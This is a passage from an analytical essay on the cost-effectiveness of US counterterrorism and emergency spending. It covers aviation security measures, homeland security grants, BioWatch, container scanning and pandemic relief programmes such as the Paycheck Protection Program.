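| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 per cent | one every 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 per cent | 2.4 a year |

The 1 per cent figure is higher than Stewart and Mueller's best estimate of 0.6 per cent, at which the marshals would pay for themselves only if there were four attempts a year. On the same assumptions, the hardened doors would pay for themselves at about one attempt every 250 years. Stewart and Mueller proposed fitting the barriers, doubling the money for armed pilots and cutting the marshals by three quarters. Keeping all the marshals as well would cost another $900 million a year and stop an extra 0.1 per cent of attempts.

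Marshals can move at short notice when intelligence points to a particular route, and hijackers may stay away for fear of meeting one. TSA relies heavily on the second argument. GAO, in *Aviation Security* (2017), found that TSA had no information on whether marshals deterred anyone, though deterrence was the main purpose of the service, which cost about $800 million a year. Officials replied, reasonably, that deterrence is difficult to measure, and DHS agreed to look for a way to do it. Deterrence still seems a weak reason to prefer marshals to cockpit doors, since a hijacker can expect a locked door on every plane and a marshal on very few.

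The doors also have weaknesses. Pilots open them for meals and toilet breaks, and a trained team could get through in seconds, after which the door would protect the attackers. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The 2008 estimate that the doors save 50 lives a year in the United States does not account for this kind of disaster. A secondary barrier would not have prevented the Germanwings crash, but it protects the cockpit while the door is open, at very little cost. Congress did not require barriers on new airliners until 2018, and the FAA took until 2023 to issue the rule.

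### Body scanners

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over the United States with explosives, which a metal detector cannot find, hidden in his underwear. TSA responded by speeding up its purchase of full-body scanners, which cost $1.2 billion a year, still without a cost-benefit analysis. Stewart and Mueller (2011) did one in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*.

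They began with a suicide bomber facing the safeguards that already existed. Ten of these operate before boarding, and they assumed that each would catch him one time in ten, so that he would get past all ten 35 per cent of the time. Passengers or crew would stop him half the time. A quarter of bombs would fail to explode, and a quarter of planes would survive the blast. Multiplied together, these figures mean that he destroys the plane in 9.8 per cent of attempts. The scanners then get three chances to spoil the plot. They might detect the bomb, push him towards a less reliable detonator, or force him to carry a smaller charge. With a 50 per cent chance of each, his success rate falls to 1.2 per cent, so the scanners stop a further 8.6 per cent of attempts. Allowing for uncertainty, Stewart and Mueller used an average of 7.5 per cent, and an average loss of $26 billion:

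$1.2 billion ÷ ($26 billion × 7.5%) = 0.615 attempts a year

*Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) describes the rate at which the scanners would be worth their cost as more than one "otherwise successful" attack every two years. This is misleading, because on the paper's own assumptions the older safeguards would defeat about nine in ten of those attempts anyway. The scanners would need to save one airliner every 22 years or so, since they cost $1.2 billion a year and saving an airliner is worth about $26 billion. Many people would find that easier to believe, but it still requires a suicide bomber to attempt an attack from an American airport more than once every two years. By the paper's count, nobody had tried to bomb an airliner from one for several decades, and none of the 124 Islamist plots in the United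 States after 2001 was aimed at an airliner there. For 90 per cent confidence that the scanners were worth the money, there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attempts a year, depending on how the uncertainty is modelled.

The scanners were also a poor match for the original security failure. Abdulmutallab boarded his flight abroad, as the shoe bomber had in 2001, and TSA's machines check only passengers boarding at American airports. GAO doubted that a scanner would have found his device. The device might not have brought the plane down either. When the BBC set off the same amount of explosive in a retired airliner, the fuselage held, though that plane was on the ground and unpressurised.

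### Watching for nervous passengers

TSA's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme put officers in airport terminals to look for signs of stress, fear or deception. Each sign added points to a passenger's score. Passengers with enough points got extra screening, and those who then passed a second threshold were referred to a police officer. TSA piloted the method at a few New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but GAO found that the pilot tested whether airports could run the programme, not whether it caught anyone. By March 2010 TSA had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 161 airports, at a cost of $212 million a year.

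That spring, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) reported that TSA had rolled out its behaviour detection programme nationwide without validating the science behind it, and had no measure of its effect on security. TSA said, presumably in its defence, that nobody had ever rigorously validated a large screening programme of this type. GAO also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through American airports without the programme's officers noticing them, according to Security Magazine's *Behavior Detection Program at Airports May Not be Effective Says GAO* (2010). This is weaker evidence against the programme than it seems, because nobody knows whether an officer was watching them or whether they had anything to hide on those trips.

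In April 2011 DHS reported that officers in SPOT, TSA's behaviour-detection programme, had identified far more "high-risk" passengers, such as people carrying forged documents, than random selection did. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) did not accept this finding, which came from a study DHS had commissioned. The officers knew which passengers had been randomly selected, which may have affected how they treated them. The study also began at 24 airports, added one after three months and 18 more after seven, so seasonal changes in the mix of passengers may have skewed the results. GAO cited four reviews, covering more than 400 studies over 60 years, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better, or only slightly better, than chance. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the behavioural signs were subjective. TSA had by then spent about $900 million on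 SPOT.

GAO recommended limiting the money for behavior detection until TSA had evidence for it. DHS refused, so GAO took the matter to Congress, which in 2015 withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency sent a report on the evidence. TSA cut its list of behavioral signs from 94 to 36 and produced 178 sources in support of them. GAO checked these for its July 2017 review, *Aviation Security*, and found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Only 20 reported original research. Five of those fell below normal research standards and 12 were irrelevant to the signs TSA cited them for. The remaining three supported eight signs, and the other 28 signs had no valid evidence.

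TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year, ten years after its national launch and seven after the first critical review. It moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million to ordinary checkpoints, which added screeners but saved taxpayers little.

A lack of evidence that SPOT worked does not prove that it failed, and its defenders could cite El Al, the Israeli airline whose methods TSA said it had drawn on. Stewart and Mueller reported in 2018 that no attack on an El Al airliner had succeeded in nearly 50 years. But Israeli officials interview every passenger, which is very different from watching a queue. Israel also puts marshals on every flight and spends about ten times as much per passenger as the United States. Copying the whole system would raise American spending on aviation security from $10 billion a year to about $100 billion.

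### What undercover testers got through

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the DHS inspector general's office had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts that year. The figure comes from a leak because the official results are classified. Jeh Johnson, then the secretary of homeland security, reassigned TSA's acting head the day ABC published its report.

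Seventy tests is a small sample, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the screeners' true detection rate for those items was probably below 12 per cent. The inspector general's office ran another round in 2017 and again found problems with the screeners, the equipment and the procedures. ABC News, citing people familiar with the results, reported a failure rate of around 80 per cent. In 2015 TSA set up a process to fix the weaknesses its own covert tests exposed. GAO reported in 2019 that TSA's testers had submitted nine weaknesses to this process, which had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. The public versions of these reviews leave out the results, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much screening has improved.

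The testers had advantages that a real attacker might lack, including knowledge of how screening works. Estimates of what a checkpoint would catch in ordinary use are much higher. One pair of researchers suggested about 50 per cent, and a former TSA chief risk officer suggested 75 to 85 per cent. The leaked figure is best read as a result for skilled attackers, who are also the most likely to bring down an airliner.

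### Can other layers make up for a weak checkpoint?

TSA has long responded to results like these by saying that the checkpoint is only one layer of security. The agency lists 21 layers, from intelligence to the passengers. Stewart and Mueller tested this argument in 2018 with a larger version of their scanner model. They took the 16 layers relevant to a bomb carried by a passenger and added two more, the chance that the bomb is defective (35 per cent) and the chance that the plane survives an explosion (50 per cent). They assumed that the checkpoint had a 30 per cent chance of stopping the bomber and that most other layers had between a 1 and 25 per cent chance. In the model, the 18 layers together stop 93.1 per cent of attempts by a competent, undeterred group. If the checkpoint catches nobody, the figure drops only to 90.1 per cent.

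Put another way, the bomber's chance of success rises from 6.9 to 9.9 per cent, an increase of more than 40 per cent, so the change is less reassuring than it looks. The calculation also wrongly treats the layers as independent. Bombers use small charges and unreliable detonators largely because they have to get past a checkpoint. Without one, fewer bombs would be duds and fewer planes would survive. In the extreme case where every bomb works and every explosion destroys the plane, the same model gives the bomber about a 30 per cent chance of success.

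Stewart and Mueller compared the benefits and costs of each security layer, including screening. They assumed 0.15 attempts a year and a loss of $25 billion. They split each layer's cost between hijackings and bombings, and between deterring attacks and stopping them.

| Layer | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Resistance by passengers and crew | $140 |
| FBI and police | $0.69 |
| Explosives-detection dogs | $0.44 |
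| No-fly list and passenger pre-screening | $0.31 |
| Checkpoints and document checks | $0.15 |
| Behaviour detection officers | $0.05 |
| Air marshals | $0.02 |

Stewart and Mueller call a measure acceptable if it returns at least 33 cents on the dollar, because they consider some extra caution reasonable when the figures are so uncertain. If measures had to return a full dollar, police work and dogs would fail too. The checkpoint's 15 cents is the least certain figure in the table. The checkpoint returns about a dollar in the extreme case above, where every bomb would be reliable and deadly without it. If it detects only 5 per cent of bombs, roughly the leaked rate from 2015, and has no effect on how bombers build them, it returns 2 cents, no better than the marshals. The evidence does not settle which case is closer to the truth. The low ranking of marshals and behaviour officers is much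 more certain, since neither has much effect on what a bomber can carry.

The cheapest way to improve the checkpoint may be to match screening to passengers' risk. Under PreCheck, TSA gives lighter, quicker screening to people it considers low-risk, mostly travellers who have applied and passed a background check, so officers can concentrate on everyone else. Stewart and Mueller assumed that this would make screening nearly 40 per cent less effective for the low-risk group and almost 30 per cent more effective for the others. With half of passengers in each group, they raised their estimate of the checkpoint's overall chance of stopping a bomber from 25 to 30 per cent. TSA was able to cut more than 1,500 screeners and save $110 million in the 2016 fiscal year.

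PreCheck's security gain depends on which queue bombers end up in. Stewart and Mueller's figures imply that they assumed about six in seven would end up in the ordinary queue. The break-even share is about four in seven, so if bombers were spread evenly between the two queues, PreCheck would make the checkpoint slightly worse than before. A terrorist group could also send its members on harmless trips to find out who gets PreCheck screening. In 2015 the inspector general reported that TSA had given PreCheck treatment to a convicted murderer who had belonged to a domestic terrorist group and had never applied for it. A screening officer recognised the traveller from the news, but a supervisor let the traveller through. PreCheck clearly saves money, but its effect on security depends on how well travellers are vetted.

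### The people who drove instead

PreCheck also shortens queues, which may save lives, because some passengers drive when air travel is slow or frightening, and driving is more dangerous. When a safety measure leads people to switch to a riskier alternative, the resulting harm is called risk substitution.

The best evidence comes from the screening of checked baggage. Congress told TSA to screen every checked bag for explosives by the end of 2002, and airports started at different times. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used the staggered start as a natural experiment in a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. They found that baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 per cent overall and 9 per cent at the 50 busiest airports, while the switch from private to federal passenger screeners had little effect. They estimated that the drop in flying led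 to about 130 more road deaths in the last three months of 2002, as some travellers drove instead. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate of 500 or more deaths a year, which appears to be that figure multiplied by four.

The fall in passengers is well established. The estimate of deaths is less certain, because it depends on how many of the missing passengers drove instead of staying at home, and how far they drove. The effect may also have faded as people got used to the new routine. Still, 500 deaths a year would be a remarkable toll. In their 2008 study, Stewart and Mueller assumed that hijackers would kill 300 people a year without new security measures. Baggage screening is aimed at bombs, not hijackers, so one number can't be subtracted from the other, but they show how easily a measure with no obvious victims can do more harm than the attacks it is meant to prevent.

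Larger estimates cover the months just after the attacks, when fear probably kept more people from flying than queues did. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes in each of the next twelve months with the average for the same month in earlier years. Traffic on interstate highways rose as flying fell, and fatal crashes were above the baseline in every month. He estimated that about 1,500 people died because they avoided flying, roughly six times the number killed on the four planes. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) allowed for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and put the toll at 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. Mueller and Stewart use the 2,300 figure for the period to the end of 2003 and attribute it to fear and screening together.

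Not everyone accepts that these people would otherwise have flown. Jenny Su and colleagues found in 2009 that the rise in road deaths in late 2001 was concentrated in the north-eastern states, close to the attacks, where citations involving alcohol or drugs also went up. They attributed this to stress, which would make people drive worse but not more. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with state-level figures showing that driving had increased most near New York and in states with plenty of highways and cars, and that road deaths had risen with it. Both explanations could be partly right, and the data are too coarse to divide the deaths between them. For judging security measures, it matters more whether people avoided flying out of fear or because of inconvenience. Baggage screening had not started in the autumn of 2001, so it can hardly have caused the deaths of those months,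 but it may have contributed to the 130 in late 2002.

### What the better measures had in common

The measures that did best cost little. Passenger resistance costs nothing, and the cockpit doors cost less in a year than the air marshals cost in three weeks. But cost is the only input in these studies that anyone has measured properly. When analysts have to guess how well each measure works and their guesses are similar, the cheap measures are bound to come out ahead. The marshals' low coverage of flights is a matter of fact, so the comparison between doors and marshals avoids this problem, but only in part.

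How well a security measure targets the actual threat is a better guide to its value than its price. The cockpit doors keep out intruders like the 2001 hijackers. The scanners were less well targeted, since they responded to a plot that began at a foreign airport. The precautions that followed the crash of TWA flight 800 were the worst targeted, because the crash turned out to be an accident. Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* cites the economist Robert Hahn's estimate that those precautions cost $200 million to $300 million per life saved. Good targeting does not guarantee value, though. Air marshals directly targeted a repeat of September 2001 and were still poor value for money.

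It also helped to be able to test a measure before buying it at scale. RTCA, which develops technical standards for aviation, set trained attackers against trained defenders to see whether crew members could protect an open cockpit door on their own. They could not do so reliably, which gave RTCA a reason to recommend a physical barrier. Nobody could run a similar trial of SPOT, because there were no terrorists in the queue to find. But TSA could have checked whether its officers agreed with one another about who looked suspicious, and whether they did better than chance with volunteers who had something to hide, before it hired 3,000 of them.

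## Did homeland security money go where the risk was?

The aviation measures at least protected something that terrorists had already attacked. Much of the other money went as grants to states and cities, which chose what to buy for their police, firefighters and emergency planners. By 2012 DHS had awarded about $35 billion this way. How well targeted that money was depends on which places got it and what they did with it.

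### A share for every state

The USA PATRIOT Act guaranteed each state at least 0.75 per cent of the main state grant programme, regardless of the state's risk. Together with smaller guarantees for some territories, this used up 40 per cent of the money. DHS divided the other 60 per cent by population.

Out of every $1 billion, each state received $7.5 million, and the remaining $600 million came to about $2 per American. Wyoming, with half a million people, got around $17 per person. California, with about 35 million, got around $2.30.

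One argument for some minimum is that a bomb squad costs roughly the same in Wyoming as in California, and a state without one is badly exposed. But a guaranteed percentage isn't based on what a squad costs, and the guaranteed amount grows whenever Congress adds money to the programme. The 9/11 Commission said in 2004 that aid should depend strictly on risk and vulnerability. Congress rewrote the formula in 2007 but kept a minimum for every state.

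### Cities that competed to be at risk

The Urban Area Security Initiative began in 2003. Congress meant it for a few densely populated cities that terrorists were likely to attack, and local officials understood it as temporary seed money. Tom Coburn, a Republican senator and persistent critic of federal spending, reviewed its first decade in *Safety at Any Price* (2012). He found that the programme had paid out $7.1 billion and that the number of urban areas on its list had grown from seven to 64 by 2010.

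Tom Ridge, by then secretary of homeland security, gave the reason at a Senate hearing in 2004, when he said he wanted a formula that would get "218 votes in the House or 51 votes in the Senate". His successor, Michael Chertoff, announced in January 2006 that DHS would allocate the money by risk instead of population. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Risk-Based Homeland Security Spending* (2006) describes mounting complaints about politics before the change. The list kept growing for another four years.

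State and local officials learned to argue for funding in terms of risk. One state official described getting onto the list as "winning the lottery", and the acting head of California's emergency agency told a reporter that his staff were always looking for "creative ways to calculate risk". Oxnard and Thousand Oaks, two quiet cities north-west of Los Angeles, argued that terrorists seldom live in the city they plan to attack, so cutting off funding to cities like theirs would endanger everyone else. DHS was poorly placed to resist these arguments, since the National Research Council had little confidence in its methods for assessing terrorism risk. When Coburn asked for the risk scores behind the grants, FEMA could supply them only for 2009 to 2011.

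The money was more concentrated than the list of recipients suggests. According to totals Coburn published, New York received $1.4 billion, a fifth of the money. Five areas (New York, Los Angeles, Washington, Chicago and the San Francisco Bay) received nearly half, and the top ten received almost two thirds. Bakersfield, California, received $1 million in ten years. Coburn accepts that the concentration on large cities fits what Congress intended.

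Coburn's examples of what cities bought attracted more attention. Columbus, Ohio, spent $98,000 on an underwater robot. Pittsburgh spent $88,000 on truck-mounted devices that emit a painful noise, which officials used on protesters at a G20 summit. Thousand Oaks planned to spend $75,000 on alarms and cameras for its arts centre. Keene, New Hampshire, a city of 23,000 people, set aside money for an armoured vehicle. Coburn attributes that money to the urban programme, but his own list of funded areas includes none in New Hampshire, so it probably came from another grant.

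These purchases are weak evidence about the programme as a whole. Coburn's staff chose which cities to examine, most of the items cost under $100,000, and he says the spending was generally within the rules. The failure of a $45 million video network in Cook County, Illinois, is more serious, as is his finding that nobody could say what the $7.1 billion had achieved. FEMA could not explain how the grants had closed particular gaps in security, and it did not issue the preparedness goals meant to guide the spending until the programme was nine years old. DHS's inspector general found in 2012 that FEMA kept awarding money without a system for checking whether earlier grants had improved anything. Coburn also blamed Congress for caring more about how much its cities received than about what they did with it.

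The programme is now smaller but secure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, the administration asked for $415.5 million for it for fiscal year 2026 and Congress provided $584 million, about 40 per cent more. Congress raised the state grants above the administration's request by almost exactly the same proportion. The administration has asked for the lower amounts again for 2027.

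### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are offices where state and local police pool information with federal agencies. They were a well-targeted response to the September 11 attacks, because agencies had failed to share information beforehand. ProPublica recalled in 2016 that the CIA had known two of the future hijackers, both al-Qaeda operatives, were in the country and never told the FBI.

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a two-year bipartisan inquiry into the centres. Its staff read more than 600 unclassified reports that the centres had sent to DHS over about a year, and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. DHS's own reviewers had declined to publish nearly a third of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking privacy rules. One centre had reported on a Muslim community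 group's reading list. DHS could not say how much it had spent on the centres. According to Security Magazine, official estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion, excluding state and city spending.

DHS quickly called the findings outdated and inaccurate. It said the subcommittee had looked only at what the centres produced and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officers. The subcommittee's parent committee also disowned the report. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes the committee's statement that fusion centres had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". DHS's best-known example of such a case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway.

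That example is weak evidence. The investigation began with an intercepted email that no fusion centre helped find, and defenders of the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records later cited the same plot as one of that programme's successes. The argument about local benefits is stronger, because written reports are only one of a centre's products. A centre that passes federal warnings to a sheriff may help even if it never sends Washington a useful report. But DHS had no measure of that benefit to compare with the cost. PolitiFact concluded that the government had kept its promise to share more intelligence but that serious questions remained about whether the sharing worked. The network survived the criticism, with more than 70 centres in 2012 and about 80 a decade later.

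### Scanning every container

American law distinguishes between screening a shipping container, which means checking its paperwork and history for signs of danger, and scanning it with imaging equipment and radiation detectors. Customs officers already had to screen every container and scan the suspicious ones. In 2007 Congress, fearing that a nuclear device could be hidden among ordinary cargo, required every container to be scanned at the foreign port before it left for the United States.

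The deadline for scanning every container was 1 July 2012, but the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* lets the secretary of homeland security postpone it by two years at a time. Janet Napolitano, then secretary, did so two months before the deadline. She told Congress in a letter that scanning everything would badly disrupt trade and that foreign ports lacked the space, FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reports. Scanners usually stand at a port's gate, so they miss containers that are moved from one ship to another.

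Mueller and Stewart put the loss from a nuclear explosion at a port at $1 trillion. If scanning every container removed a tenth of that risk, each $1 billion of yearly cost would be justified provided that terrorists would otherwise carry out such an attack at least once a century. A tenth seems optimistic. Officers already scan containers they suspect, so the extra scans would help only if the one carrying the bomb had not raised suspicion, and a group able to obtain a bomb could also send it by private boat. If scanning removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the same cost would be justified only if terrorists would otherwise carry out such an attack at least once a decade.

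Mayer and McNeill (2011), analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used the mandate as their main example of "stupid security" in *Ten Years After 9/11* and called it "wholly unworkable". It is still law, but later secretaries kept postponing it and it has never taken effect. The waivers have spared ports and importers the cost, and have let Congress avoid repealing a promise to inspect everything.

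### Sensors that detected the wrong thing

BioWatch began in 2003, after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001. Collectors in more than 30 cities draw air through filters. Workers gather the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for the DNA of a few dangerous germs. This can take up to 36 hours. An early warning would be valuable because antibiotics can save people exposed to anthrax if they take them before they fall ill.

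GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that DHS lacked reliable information about whether BioWatch could detect an attack. Officials said it could detect one big enough to cause 10,000 casualties. They had never worked out how sensitive the system would need to be to do that reliably, so they could not tell whether their test results were good or bad. Because testers cannot release live anthrax in a city, DHS relied on sealed chambers and harmless substitutes, and its computer models did not use the results.

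From 2003 to 2014, the U.S. system for detecting bioterrorism raised 149 false alarms, most of them for tularemia, a potentially fatal disease. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) cites scientists who said the sensors had apparently been picking up harmless relatives of the germ. DHS had denied that these were false positives, since something really was in the air. But health officials had to decide whether to hand out antibiotics to a city, and each time they ignored the alert, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

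Officials were probably right to dismiss the alarms. The system raised about 12 false alarms a year, so if a real attack came once in 50 years, they would see some 600 false alarms for each real one. But after decades of dismissing false alarms, they might dismiss the real one too.

BioWatch was not especially expensive, with a budget of $87 million in 2014, according to the public radio station WRVO (2015). Suppose that a timely warning would save 1,000 lives, worth $6.5 billion at the usual valuation. A system certain to provide that warning would pay for itself if an attack came once every 75 years. With only a one in ten chance of providing it, the system would pay for itself if an attack came every seven or eight years. Whether the programme was worth the money therefore depends on the missing test results.

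GAO advised DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until it knew what the existing system could do. DHS agreed, but GAO later closed that recommendation as not implemented. DHS cancelled one faster replacement in 2014 and another upgrade in 2018, then delayed a third. *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article that attributes such cancellations to a lack of money. GAO, however, reported that DHS cancelled the 2018 upgrade after testing the technology and finding it neither feasible nor affordable.

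BioWatch's sensors are still running. Al Mauroni, who writes about weapons of mass destruction, thinks nobody wanted to close a programme that might just detect an attack, for fear of being blamed if an attack followed. In April 2026 Congress dismantled the DHS office that had managed BioWatch and gave FEMA $84 million, close to BioWatch's old budget, for a "Biological Support Program". HSToday's *Trump FY2027 Budget Proposes Record Homeland Security Boost, $1.5T Defense Spending Surge* reports that the president's 2027 request would also keep BioWatch, but in DHS's cybersecurity agency.

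DHS may spend more on biosurveillance. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reports that the department's science directorate is considering new test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. The directorate already runs about 16 detection technologies side by side in New York's subway. If DHS finishes those trials before it buys anything, it will have done what GAO asked for in 2015.

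### Boston, and other uses for the equipment

Defenders of the grants say the training and equipment have helped in real emergencies, and they often cite Boston. Two bombs near the finish line of the city's 2013 marathon injured more than 260 people, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The Boston area had received $173 million in urban grants over the previous decade, and its police, fire and ambulance crews had practiced responding to attacks together in exercises partly funded by the grants. Four days after the bombing, police used a helicopter's infrared camera to confirm that the surviving bomber was hiding in a boat.

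It is hard to say how much of this the grants achieved. Boston has several of the country's best trauma hospitals, the marathon had a staffed medical tent near the finish, and the bombs went off close to a hospital shift change, when twice the usual staff were on hand. A resident first noticed that something was wrong with the boat. If each life saved is valued at $6.5 million, the grants would have had to save about 27 lives over the decade to cover their cost. That is possible, since the city also dealt with fires, crashes and storms, but 27 lives is a lot to attribute to the bombing response alone.

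The record on prevention is worse. Boston had a fusion centre, but the city's police commissioner told Congress that the FBI had not informed his department of a 2011 Russian warning about the older of the two bombers. The FBI replied that Boston officers on its joint task force could have looked it up. Either way, the local police did not act on the warning, much as in 2001.

Boston also complicates the case against lobbying. It was not among the first seven cities, and in April 2003 the entire Massachusetts congressional delegation wrote to Ridge to ask why. Boston joined the programme that year. The delegation turned out to have judged the risk better than the officials who drew up the original list, but so many cities were lobbying that at least one was likely to be right.

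The bombing was terrorism, so it mostly tests whether the grants did the job Congress intended. There is less evidence about other emergencies. A former federal official wrote in The Hill that the committees overseeing BioWatch in Seattle were the only place where the area's health and public safety leaders met regularly, and that this group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States. The sensors played no part in that detection, since the first known patient went to a clinic after a trip to Wuhan. The meetings may well have helped the city respond, but a city can hold such meetings without buying sensors.

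Columbus wanted its underwater robot for rescues, and it may have been a sensible purchase. But money meant for every emergency should go where fires, floods and accidents are most common, and each purchase should be compared with other ways of helping there. Paying for the robot out of a terrorism budget avoids that comparison, even though Congress already funds programmes for general emergencies, including $684 million for fire departments in 2026.

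### Why the money spreads

A grant of a few million dollars matters a great deal to the member of Congress whose city receives it, while New York hardly notices its share of the loss. Because only a few of the 435 House districts contain likely targets, a programme confined to those targets would struggle to win Ridge's 218 votes, a House majority. Some spreading may therefore be necessary to have a programme at all, but it continues long after the programme has passed. In December 2011, with cuts on the way, members of the House formed a caucus to protect the urban grants. Government Executive's *America Cannot Stop Every Terror Attack* also describes officials, contractors and grant recipients who help keep the money moving whenever it seems likely to slow.

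Spending is easy to justify as security because terrorists could strike anywhere. Any theatre, jail or festival qualifies as a possible target, and almost anything a police force buys has some connection with stopping an attack. A town outside a flood plain, by contrast, cannot plausibly ask for a levee. FEMA accepted nearly any purchase with broad ties to preventing terrorism, and without a measure of results, nobody could show that a camera in Thousand Oaks was worth less than one in Manhattan.

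Oversight did little to narrow the category, partly because 119 congressional committees and subcommittees claimed jurisdiction over DHS. The journalist Steven Brill, whose 2016 investigation ProPublica summarises, calculated that the government had spent $100 billion to $150 billion on equipment and programmes that did not work. His total depends on what counts as a failure, and for much of the spending described here nobody collected the evidence needed to judge whether it worked.

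The urban programme contracted sharply once, between 2010 and 2012, when a 41 per cent fall in its budget reduced the number of funded areas from 64 to 31. FEMA did not know what the money had achieved in the dropped areas.

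## What did pandemic measures show about acting fast?

In the spring of 2020 governments had weeks to act, whereas Congress had twenty years to find out what its homeland security grants were buying. Delay had seldom done as much harm after 2001 as it would in the pandemic, because firms would close, hospitals would run out of masks and the virus would spread. Officials gave up a good deal of targeting to move quickly, and evaluators have since tried to work out what was lost and whether that was necessary.

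### Loans for almost every small business

The Paycheck Protection Program was the main American attempt to save jobs in small firms. Congress created it in March 2020 to lend firms with fewer than 500 employees up to $10 million each, without collateral. The government would forgive a loan if the firm kept its workforce and wages close to their earlier level. Applicants had to certify that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary, but did not have to show lost sales. The first $349 billion ran out in 13 days. The programme eventually lent about $800 billion, which, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, was roughly the cost of all three rounds of stimulus cheques to households.

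In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) traced who ended up with the money. They first estimated how much went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, partly by using a payroll company's records to compare firms just under the 500-employee limit with similar firms just over it. They then divided the rest between creditors and suppliers who might have gone unpaid and owners who would have kept their staff and paid their bills anyway. They also estimated how rich the recipients were.

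"The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program" estimated that the program's loans preserved 2 to 3 million job-years (one job for one year) over 14 months, at a cost of $170,000 to $257,000 each. Only 23 to 34 per cent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. That share comes to about $58,000 to $59,000 per job-year, roughly what such a job paid, so the government spent about three to four and a half times a worker's pay to keep that worker employed. About three quarters of the benefit went to the richest fifth of households.

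The estimates are less certain than they look. Results from firms with almost 500 employees are a poor guide to restaurants with eight, where a loan may have made more difference. Multiplying the job-years by the cost of each gives about $510 billion, close to what the programme lent in 2020, so the figures seem to leave out the second round of loans in 2021. Some of the money that didn't protect threatened jobs still helped, because it paid struggling landlords and suppliers. But if the purpose was to protect paychecks, most of the spending did not achieve it.

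Autor and colleagues attribute the programme's speed, its high cost per job and its bias towards the well-off to the United States' lack of an administrative system for telling struggling firms from thriving ones. Congress therefore offered the loans to nearly all firms, and 93 per cent of small businesses took at least one. Other rich countries had better records and targeted their aid more closely at firms in distress.

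Payroll records were not enough to target aid well, however. Australia paid its wage subsidy, JobKeeper, through a tax office that already received payroll data from most employers. Its Treasury still found in 2021 that about A$27 billion of the A$89 billion total went to firms whose turnover had not fallen by the required amount. Firms had qualified on forecast turnover, and the law did not make them repay if the forecast proved wrong. The United States managed some targeting without a new system. When Congress reopened the loans in December 2020, it required firms seeking a second one to show that their revenue had fallen by a quarter. Congress could hardly have required this in April, when losses had barely begun, but it could have made loan forgiveness depend on firms later showing the same loss.

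### Fraud in the relief loans

The Small Business Administration (SBA) paid out about $1.2 trillion through the Paycheck Protection Program and a second scheme that made disaster loans directly to firms. The agency's inspector general estimated in *Fraud Landscape* (SBA OIG, 2023) that more than $200 billion of this, at least 17 per cent, had gone to potentially fraudulent applicants. The inspector general said that the agency, "in the rush" to pay, had weakened or removed the controls that would have kept them out.

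Fortune (2023) reports suspected fraud in $136 billion of the disaster loans, a third of the money lent under that scheme, and in $64 billion of the Paycheck Protection loans, about 8 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that banks made most of the Paycheck Protection loans and already knew many of the borrowers, while the SBA was dealing with millions of strangers. Consistent with this, the economists John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan found that suspicious Paycheck Protection loans were much more common among online lenders than among traditional banks.

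The SBA rejected the estimate, saying the inspector general's method had "serious flaws that significantly overestimate fraud" (Axios, *Government watchdog estimates U.S. lost $200 billion to COVID fraud*, 2023), and put the likely figure at $36 billion. Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. The inspector general looked for warning signs, such as several applications from one internet address, which can have innocent explanations. The courts have dealt with too few cases to settle the matter. By May 2023 investigators had more than 90,000 leads worth pursuing and 529 convictions. By the inspector general's count, nearly $30 billion had been returned to the government or seized.

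Congress had also created a Pandemic Response Accountability Committee in March 2020, made up of inspectors general from across the government. Its most useful work was to combine records that agencies held separately. When its analysts compared loan applications with Social Security records, they found nearly 70,000 suspect Social Security numbers on successful applications, according to Good Morning America. The committee put the value of those loans at $5.4 billion. In 2025 it estimated that running this kind of check before payment, across several relief programmes, would have flagged $79 billion. Such a check takes a computer very little time, so it need not have slowed the programmes much. In April 2020 the programmes lacked the link between the databases and the legal agreements to share them.

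Between 66 and 77 per cent of the Paycheck Protection Program's money went, legally, to something other than threatened jobs. Fraud attracted the indictments and headlines, but it took about 8 per cent even by the inspector general's count.

### Paying for vaccines before the trials ended

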